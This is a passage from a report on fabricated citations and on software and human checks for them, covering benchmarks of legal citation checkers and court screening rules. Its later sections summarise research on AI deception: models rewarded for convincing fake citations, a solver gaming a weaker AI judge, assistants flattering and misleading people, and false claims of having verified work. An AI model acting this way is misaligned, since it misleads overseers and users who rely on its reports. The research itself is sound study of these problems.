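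Neither moderation nor peer review was designed to find fabricated citations. Moderators do not systematically audit references, and peer reviewers usually concentrate on methods and results. Adding more readers of this kind helps little, as a case from machine learning shows. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 fabricated citations in about 50 papers that the NeurIPS conference had accepted for 2025. Three to five reviewers had passed each paper. If each reviewer independently had a 5% chance of noticing a particular fake, five of them would still miss it 77% of the time. If none of them looked up references, adding more reviewers would not improve the odds.

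The NeurIPS papers have the same limitation as court records, because they exclude any paper that reviewers rejected for its fake references. They also made up only about 1% of the accepted papers, and an invented reference does not necessarily make the experiments wrong. But they show that several expert reviewers, each formally responsible for judging a paper, can all miss an error that a search would reveal in seconds.

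An automatic lookup would suit this problem better than another reviewer, but the audit by Zhao and colleagues shows why a journal could not reject every paper with an unmatched reference. Their first search failed to match 4.9% of references, about 12 times the rate of invented ones on arXiv in August 2025, so most of the unmatched references must have been false alarms. Authors could clear up many of these by supplying a link or a copy, which an editor could check much faster than investigating each reference.

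### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for every listed author of a submission with fabricated references. This imposes a much stronger individual duty than most lawyers face. A researcher in a fast-moving field who cannot post preprints for a year may lose credit for discoveries, and the ban does not depend on a judge's leniency.

The ban applies in full to each author, so it avoids the free-rider problem that a shared penalty creates. It also gives senior researchers a reason to ask junior colleagues where the references came from.

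One objection to holding every author responsible is that some have little control over the reference list. A statistician who ran one analysis, or a doctor who recruited patients, may see the final draft a day before submission and not know much of the literature it cites. They can still look up the references, so they are better placed than the operators in Elish's examples. But a large team may change its references several times after the last person has checked them. It would be fairer to make one named author check the final list, and to punish the others only if they knew about a problem or had agreed to share the checking.

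A strictly enforced ban would also be disproportionate. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, so the ban would mainly punish people whose papers are otherwise real. With more than 3,000 invented references a month, it would punish a great many of them. If arXiv enforces the ban only in flagrant cases, most authors will face a small chance of a severe penalty, which is also the weakness of court sanctions.

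The ban's effect therefore depends on detection. Four-fifths of invented references pass moderation, and moderators reject the rest mostly for other reasons, so an author who skips the check runs little risk. arXiv could raise that risk by looking up the references in every submission. It could then also return papers with unmatched references and ask the authors to correct or document each one, which would keep fabrications out without banning anyone. The ban would then be most useful against authors who lied in response or kept submitting invented references after a warning.

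The audit's data end nine months before the ban was announced, so they can't yet show whether the ban has worked. Repeating the audit would be a good test. Researchers could track the monthly rate of invented references on arXiv before and after May 2026 and compare it with the rate on preprint sites that did not introduce a ban. They would need to include rejected manuscripts, because otherwise a fall on arXiv could mean either that authors had started checking their references or that moderators had started catching more of the errors authors missed.

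## Tests of software that checks citations and claims

Papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 contained about 860,000 references, based on figures from Zhao and colleagues. Moderators could not look up that many by hand, so checking every submission would require software. Researchers have begun to test such software, mostly on legal documents, and the results vary greatly with the kind of error.

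### How an automatic check works

A legal citation gives the name of a case and its location. For example, *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 is on page 1338 of volume 15 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series. A full check of a citation has six steps.

1. Find each citation, along with any quotation and the claim it supports. Later references to a case may shrink to something like "*Id.* at 809", and if the software overlooks one, nothing after this step can catch an error in it.
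2. Look up the citation in a database. The Free Law Project's service, which Hicks describes, compares citations with more than 18 million in its free CourtListener collection. Real cases can be missing. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the 27,949 distinct citations that researchers extracted from older appeal briefs for *Who Checks the Citations?*
3. Compare the case names. This catches an invented name on a real citation, as with *Petersen* in *Mata*. But lawyers also make typing errors, such as *Plyer v. Doe* for *Plyler v. Doe*, so a strict comparison causes false alarms and a loose one lets some wrong names through.
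4. Fetch the text of the case. A database may list a case but lack its text or its official page numbers.
5. Compare any quotation with the text. Harmless differences, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking", can trigger a false alarm.
6. Judge whether the case supports the claim. No database holds the answer, so a person or a language model has to read the case.

An example from medicine shows why the last step matters. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. The letter now has more than 1,700 citations, many of which present it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter is real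 and a paper can quote it accurately, so the first five steps would find nothing wrong.

### The Princeton benchmark

In June 2026 Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton published a test of the whole sequence in *Who Checks the Citations?* They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what real cases held, checked these against Westlaw, and found 42 correct. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the combined set contain an error.

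The researchers let each model search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt, and scored it on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. The table compares the system that caught the most errors, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, with the system whose warnings were most often right, which was Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations caught | 100% | 93.5% |
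| Wrong case names caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page numbers caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented sources caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors caught (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5's perfect scores in the first two rows are encouraging, but the invented citations were easier to catch than many that chatbots produce. The researchers cited series of law reports that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A more plausible invention will still usually lead either to nothing or to a different case, and GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name.

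Page numbers were the hardest to check, mainly because free databases often lack them. Of the opinions the systems retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. A wrong page number usually does little harm beyond wasting the reader's time.

The researchers made the misquotations subtle by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" an exception to "resides within" it. A system that catches 95% of these should catch most of the wholly invented quotations in briefs like the one in *Noland*.

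GPT-5 missed about one misrepresented source in six. The miss rate would probably be higher for obscure cases, because the researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could match. Some of the failures look fixable. More than a third of the analysed misses happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps, and about three in ten had causes such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format. Both kinds of failure could get worse in full briefs, because the typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

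GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made. One brief, for instance, cited volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. Newer versions of both models are now available, so current systems would probably score higher.

### What the scores imply about false alarms

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a checker flags, so it equals 100% minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines the two:

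F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844), or 55%. A system with that score can still catch most errors. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 from individual pieces of flagged text, such as a citation, a quotation or a statement of what a case held, so the F1 score is not the share of briefs that the system judges correctly.

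For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 caught about 84, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct, so it must also have raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code caught 63 of every 100 errors and raised about 20 false alarms.

Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but that does not make it the better choice for everyone, because F1 gives missed errors and false alarms the same weight. A lawyer may lose five minutes to a false alarm but could be sanctioned over a missed fabrication.

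The choice also depends on how common errors are. The benchmark has about 306 correct citations for every 100 wrong ones, so GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms per 100 correct citations and Claude Code about six. If these rates held for 1,000 citations of which only ten were wrong, GPT-5 would raise about 400 false alarms and Claude Code about 60.

| System | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
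|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 2 | 396 |
| Claude Code | 6 | 4 | 64 |

These are rough estimates, since the software can flag one citation several times and real briefs contain a different mix of errors. When errors are rare, using GPT-5 instead of Claude Code would add about 150 false alarms for each extra error caught, or around 13 hours of work at five minutes per flag. In the benchmark, where errors are common, it adds only about five false alarms per extra error caught, or 24 minutes of work. GPT-5 would therefore suit someone checking a draft straight from an unreliable chatbot, and Claude Code would suit a firm whose drafts are already fairly clean.

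A long list of false alarms can also make people careless. If only one flag in 50 is real, a reviewer who has dismissed the first 40 is likely to dismiss the next one quickly, much as people searching images miss rare targets.

Many false alarms occur because software treats a missing record as proof of fabrication. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it looked for other evidence, such as other opinions that cited the same case.

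### Ten flags among 1,356 citations

The artificial intelligence conference AAAI supplied an AI-written review of each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,356 citations from a random sample of 100 of these reviews through GPTZero's checker, which classed 1,346 as valid, eight as "unsure" and two as "fake".

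The researchers looked up the ten flagged citations and found that all eight marked "unsure" were correct. Of the two marked "fake", one was a real technical manual, which the checker was not designed to recognise. The other was a real paper that the review had cited with the wrong venue, which was the only error among the ten and a minor one.

This checker would be far easier to use than GPT-5, despite its lower precision (10% versus 40.8%). It raised nine false alarms among 1,355 correct citations, a rate of about 0.7%, and a person could resolve all ten flags in about an hour. Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the checker, so an institution can better predict its workload from the number of false alarms a tool raises per 100 correct citations.

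The exercise does not measure the checker's miss rate, because the researchers checked by hand only the citations it had flagged. The references it tested were also from AI-written reviews, produced by a system that could search the web and criticised its own drafts. The papers under review might have contained more errors than those reviews did.

### Whether a source supports a claim

In the Princeton benchmark, a system could fail on a misrepresented source because it never found the text or because it misread what it found. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested only the reading, by giving seven language models the full court opinion and a single claim about it. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

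A language model wrote 849 accurate claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, then turned these into 2,547 faulty ones. Two-thirds of the faulty claims contradict the opinion, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. The rest add plausible details that are not in the opinion, such as a filing date or a precedent the court never cited.

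The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. Across all seven, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the opinion did not address. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. A model can identify a contradiction from one conflicting passage, but to establish that support is absent, it must check the whole opinion without relying on legal information from its training.

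The models recognised 97.8% of the accurate claims, so false alarms were rare. This is much better than the Princeton result, which suggests that much of the difficulty in the Princeton test came from finding the right text and picking out the claims, although the two tests also used different models and errors.

Demir and Canbaz suggest that combining several models, for instance by majority vote, could substantially reduce errors, but their own data are less favourable to voting. On 158 claims, at least four of the seven models were wrong, so a majority vote could be wrong on as many as 4.7% of the claims, compared with about 3% for the best model alone. This is because the models tended to misjudge the same claims. At least three models misjudged the same claim 290 times, compared with the roughly 50 times expected if their mistakes had been independent.

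A person could instead review every claim that any of the seven models doubted, which would make better use of the models' disagreements. Faulty claims would then escape review only if all seven models accepted them, and all seven were wrong about only eight of the 3,396 claims. This rule would produce more false alarms, since each additional model adds some of its own.

Some of the apparent mistakes are also debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as unsupported because the opinion named only the section of New York's traffic law that covers this offence, but a judge would probably accept the claim.

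### Certifying some claims and leaving the rest to people

A checker can also leave a claim undecided. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built one that does this for papers in which AI agents report their own experiments. To test it, they labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these, just as a lookup that checks only whether a case exists would accept a real case that has been misrepresented.

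Their checker uses ordinary code and no language model. It looks up each number from the paper in the agent's result files and compares the words around it in the paper with its label in the file. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers as decoys, and certifies the original only if the words match well enough and better than they do for any decoy. It certified 0.8749 in one paper because both the sentence and the label in the file described a "half-chain entropy". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared in the files 24 times, but the closest match was a configuration setting, so the checker left it undecided.

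The checker certified 23% of the claims. People who labelled the claims without seeing its verdicts agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they examined, or 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). At these rates, in a paper with 100 numerical claims, the checker would certify about 23, about two of them wrongly, and leave 77 for people to check. Between 57% and 72% of the claims it left undecided were traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would mostly reject sound numbers.

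Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A more cautious checker therefore saves people less work, but they have better reason not to recheck what it approves.

The benefit depends on whether anyone checks the other 77. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203, and found that reviewers check citations selectively and consider this less important than other parts of a review. Of six major computing conferences, only one had guidelines that encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and they did not specify which or how many. A journal that adopts a checker would need to assign the undecided claims to someone or ask the authors for the source.

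### Checks at the point of filing

A lawyer who runs a checker voluntarily is still carrying out an individual duty, because the filing goes ahead if they forget. The federal appeals court based in Denver still relies on individual duty. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. Princeton CITP proposes a structural control instead, with courts automatically screening citations before or when a document arrives.

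Princeton CITP's closest working example is from Los Angeles County, where a collaboration with Stanford introduced AI tools that screen default judgments for defects. The example shows that a court can make an automated check part of its process, but screening judgments is a different task from checking citations, and Princeton CITP gives no results for the tools. Vendors also sell citation screening to courts. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* compares cited authorities with real sources and sends every flag to a reviewer. The company promises that the software never rejects a filing automatically.

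Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a free, open-source tool that checks whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text. The developers tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement gives no miss rate. Because every filing in the test contained false citations, the results also cannot show how often the tool would flag a filing that has none.

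One computer running around the clock could process 180 documents a day at eight minutes each, so staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Suppose a court receives 500 briefs a week with 30 citations each. If a CourtListener lookup failed to match 10% of real citations, it would produce 1,500 false alarms a week, which would take 125 hours to clear at five minutes each. The court could instead ask whoever filed each brief for copies of the cases that weren't matched. That would be about three citations per brief, or 15 minutes' work for a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription.

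A *hyperlink rule* would make the filer check citations from the start. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that every citation in an electronic filing link to the authority itself, on an official site or in a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case should find nothing to link to. An administrative order from 2020, before AI-fabricated citations became a problem, already allows judges in New York's Commercial Division to require links to legal authorities.

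The proposal has several weak points. A lawyer may omit the link after certifying in good faith that the authority is "not reasonably available in electronic form". Schwartz, who thought the missing cases in *Mata* might be unpublished, could have believed he qualified. Other exceptions cover undue burden and the limits of the court's filing system. A hurried lawyer might also replace an invented case with a real one that does not support the argument, which is harder to catch than a fabricated citation. National Law Review accepts that the rule would not stop lawyers from mischaracterising real cases.

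Software could strengthen the rule by opening each link and comparing the case name and any quotation with the linked text. Without that step, the rule depends on whoever adds the link also looking at the page.

### People without lawyers

The model rule exempts people who represent themselves unless a judge orders otherwise. By Vaquill's count, these people make up 59% of the known American cases, so the rule would leave out most of the filings that have caused trouble. Including them would also be a problem, because many cannot access the databases that hold the cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 per query and that the federal courts' records system charges by the page.

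False alarms do the most harm to people without lawyers. If a filing system rejects a correct citation because CourtListener lacks the case, a lawyer can attach a copy from Westlaw. Someone without a subscription may have to drop a valid argument or miss a deadline. Judges can allow for such difficulties. In New York, one person without a lawyer said they had no access to specialised legal resources, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that judges there have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers. A filing system that automatically rejected documents would prevent judges from making such allowances.

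A better arrangement would be for the court to accept the filing, tell the person which citations the software could not match, and have an employee with database access look those up.

Free access to case law would address the cause. Canada's CanLII, a non-profit database, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal could therefore reasonably remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The same access would reduce false alarms in automatic checks, and official page numbers would help with the errors that the Princeton systems had the most trouble with. But software cannot always use judgments that people can read for free. When Princeton CITP published its proposal in May 2026, CanLII did not allow automated access by AI agents.

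### Documents marked as checked

Screening could also lead to omission errors, if a clerk assumes that a brief's citations are sound because it has passed the court's check.

The harm from this depends on what the software tested. Suppose a clerk normally catches half of all misrepresented sources, but only a fifth when a brief is marked "checked". If the mark comes from software that reads the cases and catches 83% of these errors, the share that gets past both falls from 50% to about 14% (0.17 × 0.80), assuming their misses are independent. If the mark comes from a lookup that doesn't read the cases, the share rises from 50% to 80%, though the lookup would still remove invented citations.

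A court could reduce this risk by replacing the general mark with a record of the checks completed for each citation. For a typical case, the record might show that the citation exists and the name matches, that the quotation appears in the text, and that nobody has yet compared the holding with the claim.

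## What happens to checking as models become more capable and persuasive

It still takes a careful reader to compare a holding with what a brief claims about it. As models improve, people use them to produce more documents, and a smaller share of those documents contains errors. But the remaining errors are harder to recognise, and the prose around them is more convincing. Of these changes, only the lower error rate reduces the number of errors that get through, but people also overlook a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

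### A worked example

Suppose an office produces 100 documents a week, 10% are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, so two get through each week. The office then adopts a better model and produces 2,000 documents a week. Only 1% are faulty, but the faults are harder to spot and reviewers catch 40% of them, so 12 get through each week, although the model errs a tenth as often. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

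| Situation | Documents | Faulty | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| More output | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| More output, rarer errors | 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| More output, rarer errors, lower catch rate | 2,000 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The number of faulty documents that get past checkers is the total number of documents multiplied by the share that are faulty and by the share of faulty ones that checkers miss. If output rises twentyfold, the faulty share falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and the miss rate triples from 20% to 60%, six times as many faulty documents get through.

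Reviewers catch eight faulty documents a week both before and after the change, so an office that counts only the errors they catch would not notice the change. To keep the number they miss at two, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the faulty documents.

If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the weekly reviewing time also rises, from 50 hours for the old workload to 1,000 for the new one. The time spent per fault caught rises from about six hours to 125. If the office still has only 50 hours, each document gets 90 seconds, which alone could halve the catch rate.

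With the new model's error rate and the lower catch rate, the office lets more faulty documents through than before only if it produces more than about 333 documents a week. Each client is better off, because the chance that a given document is faulty and gets through falls from 2% to 0.6%. But a court that receives all the documents now receives more faulty ones than before.

An automatic lookup can run on 2,000 documents almost as easily as on 100. If half of the 20 faulty documents had no errors except invented citations, and a lookup caught them all, reviewers would face the other ten and, at the same catch rate, miss six. That is half as many as would get through without the lookup, but still three times as many as under the old model.

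### Output and error rates so far

Good evidence shows that people in law are using AI more, but how much more they file is less clear. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, the share of summer associates using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% within a year. *Who Checks the Citations?* predicts that filings will grow through a legal version of the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total. If AI makes briefs cheaper to draft, people will file briefs they would not previously have paid for.

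The same Princeton researchers ran the test of eight ChatGPT generations mentioned earlier. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case.

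The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. At that length, these rates would produce nearly three invented citations per document for the early GPT-3.5 models, about 0.14 for the best GPT-4o release, and 0.7 for GPT-5.1.

Errors have become rarer since 2023, as in the worked example, but not with every release. The series ends before the models of 2026, so the current rate could be much lower. The prompts asked for the kinds of documents that had already got people into trouble in court, so the error rates may be higher than in everyday use. But the count leaves out citations of real cases that do not support the point they are cited for.

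Newer models in the series also made each document harder to check, because they cited more cases and more obscure ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, whereas for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. A lawyer is less likely to know what an obscure case held, though such a case can improve a brief because it may fit the facts more closely than a landmark case does.

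### Errors that look like ordinary legal work

When a model stops inventing cases, its remaining mistakes tend to be ones that a lookup cannot find. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which AI-written briefs sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator could catch that mistake, but a reviewer will notice that a brief has dropped a strong argument only if they know the earlier filings and think of the argument themselves.

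An earlier Harvey benchmark shows how much such omissions matter. Experts listed the facts, conclusions, citations and analytical steps that a good answer to each legal task must include, and an answer passed only if it had all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing on 7.1% of tasks, though later models score higher. An answer that failed may have lacked only one item, and such an answer is hard to review because nearly everything in it is right. The graders could compare it with an expert's list, but a partner reading a junior lawyer's draft usually has no such list.

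Vals AI, which tests models on legal research, found that every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required it to reconcile different courts, jurisdictions or bodies of law. More searching did not reliably help. Claude Fable 5 came second with about 40 tool calls per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol made about 173 for a similar score. A long record of searches is therefore poor evidence that the answer is sound. Reviewers could reasonably spend more of their time on passages where the cited courts disagree.

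Longer pieces of reasoning give a model more chances to go wrong. *CourtReasoner*, a 2025 benchmark in which models argued both sides of real disputes, found invalid arguments in more than 60% of the outputs from leading models. That figure is probably out of date, but this kind of error is still relevant because a checker can't look up invalid arguments in a database.

Stronger models' mistakes appear to be harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged samples of the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a stronger model had written the solutions, the checkers rejected far fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones.

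A stronger model's wrong answers are harder to catch, probably because they are better constructed. Strong models do fail mainly on hard problems, but Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often checkers rejected wrong answers to it. Checking can therefore narrow the advantage of buying a stronger model. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between a small Gemma model and one three times its size shrank by 75.7%, partly because the small model's mistakes were easier to remove. Institutions should test a model together with its checker, because the model that performs best alone may not perform best with a checker.

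All the checkers in that experiment were AI models. To test whether people have the same difficulty, researchers could give human reviewers drafts from a weak and a strong model, with the same number of errors in each, and compare how many they catch.

Indirect evidence suggests that people would struggle to check more capable models. Reviewers are least likely to notice mistakes that they would have made themselves. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined the logical mistakes of 38 models and found that mistakes that a theory of human reasoning predicts people would also make were a larger share of the total in stronger models. The correlation was moderate (0.36), and if stronger models make fewer mistakes overall, they may not make more of this kind.

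Plausibility also affects AI checkers, especially when they check their own work. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used a score, *d*′ (d-prime), to measure how well a small language model could tell right answers from wrong ones, where 0 means guessing.

| Wrong answers to detect | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 5.08 |
| From another source, easy to reject | 3.07 |
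| From another source, plausible | 2.57 |
| The model's own | 1.78 |

The model had the most trouble with its own wrong answers, presumably because it had already rated them the most plausible. Larger models may do better, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check its own citations, as Schwartz did, is probably giving it the hardest version of the task.

### Whether training rewards convincing mistakes

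Developers refine a model after its initial training, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, this *post-training* may reward the model for being convincing. In *reward hacking*, a model scores well on the training measure but does worse at what that measure was meant to capture.

Wen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 that models can learn from human feedback to mislead their evaluators, even when nobody intends it. Researchers have since studied whether invented citations arise in the same way, and whether a different training method can prevent the problem.

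*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared the same open-weight models before and after post-training, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and the rest had no correct source, so any citation given for them was invented. The overall fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. These figures are far higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because two-thirds of the questions were chosen to make honest citation difficult or impossible.

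Naboulsi then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the original ones. The difference between the two effects was 41.5 percentage points across 15 model versions. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so longer answers alone don't explain the increase. A law firm that tells its staff to "always ask the AI for sources" could end up with more invented sources, unless the tool can cite only documents it has opened.

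A further test showed how a careless rater would encourage this. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the citations were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". If rewards caused the fabrication, post-training should have increased it most in the conditions that most encouraged it, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply citations they did not have. To settle this, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

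In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw only the question and the solution. As training continued, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

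The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but the lasting benefit matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training to get the peak.

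The critic works much like opposing counsel, who found most of the fabrications in the court cases. It has the same weakness, because it also gains from winning when it is wrong. In early trials, the judge favoured length, so critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another team in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. An adversarial reader is therefore a useful control only if someone limits what it can gain by overstating its case.

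### How people respond to a persuasive assistant

If training can produce a model that misleads an AI judge, that model may mislead people too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which language models changed political opinions as effectively as professional consultants, and were better than humans at convincing people of both true and false statements. Most such experiments involve one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and people who use the same assistant every day might learn when to distrust it.

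To test this, the researchers asked participants 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

People learned to tell good assistants from bad ones only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without it, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. People generally trusted the assistant at first and became sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

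This is a serious problem for individual verification duties, because a lawyer who does not open the cited cases may get no feedback for months, and feedback becomes rarer as errors become rarer. Lookups and planted errors would provide the feedback these participants lacked.

Assistants that could argue were also much more persuasive than a plain statement of the supposed answer. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who enjoy mental effort resisted best, and such people also gained the most from the forcing steps in the meal experiment.

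The experiments make people look somewhat more gullible than they would be at work, because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and told participants not to look anything up. The results therefore apply best to a reviewer who judges a draft by whether its argument sounds right. They do not show that a chatbot would change a lawyer's mind after the lawyer has opened a cited case and found that it concerns something else. The experiments also varied how often the assistant was right, so they cannot show whether more capable models are more misleading.

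In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool make mistakes on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more mistakes they saw, the less they were willing to pay to use the tool. That response is sensible, but it implies that people will rely more on a model that makes few visible mistakes, even when its mistakes are hard to see. The experiment measured reliance and did not test whether people caught errors.

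Many organisations plan to send people only the items on which a model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items. Participants who could see the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion did little better than those who adopted it, answering correctly 28.9% of the time compared with 22.0%. Deference was therefore only part of the problem, since the questions that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The researchers did not find the same over-reliance when participants worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

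Withholding the model's conclusion may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. Showing the AI's verdict or explanation helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Showing just the search results and the evidence the AI had selected was the only version that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is a promising structural control for legal work, where a tool could show the relevant passages of a cited case but hide its opinion on whether they support the brief. It would work less well if the model selected misleading passages, and the experiment may understate this risk because the evidence may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong.

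An experiment on AI overseers also shows the importance of visible evidence and gives some reason for optimism. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The overseers always had the customer review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked them, including a false claim that it had verified the requirement it had broken.

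The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors, however detailed the false accounts were. But detailed accounts led some overseers to reject more good recommendations. In the most affected model, the rate of these wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while in the two most advanced models it barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name sharply reduced wrong rejections, because overseers no longer had to infer which restaurant the review described.

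These were simple tasks with a single fault and the evidence already on the screen. In a legal brief, the evidence is in another document, and the checker has to decide to open it. The result therefore supports putting the cited passage, clearly labelled, next to the claim before anyone judges the claim. It also suggests that a long account of how the AI checked its work could waste reviewers' time even if it deceives nobody.

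### AI checkers with the same blind spots

AI models can check more work than people can, but how well one model checks another depends on whether they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and so were accurate models from different companies. If that trend continues, leading models will become less useful as checks on each other even as each becomes more accurate.

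Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have gotten wrong itself. If an office upgrades the model that writes its documents but keeps an old checker, it should therefore expect more false alarms.

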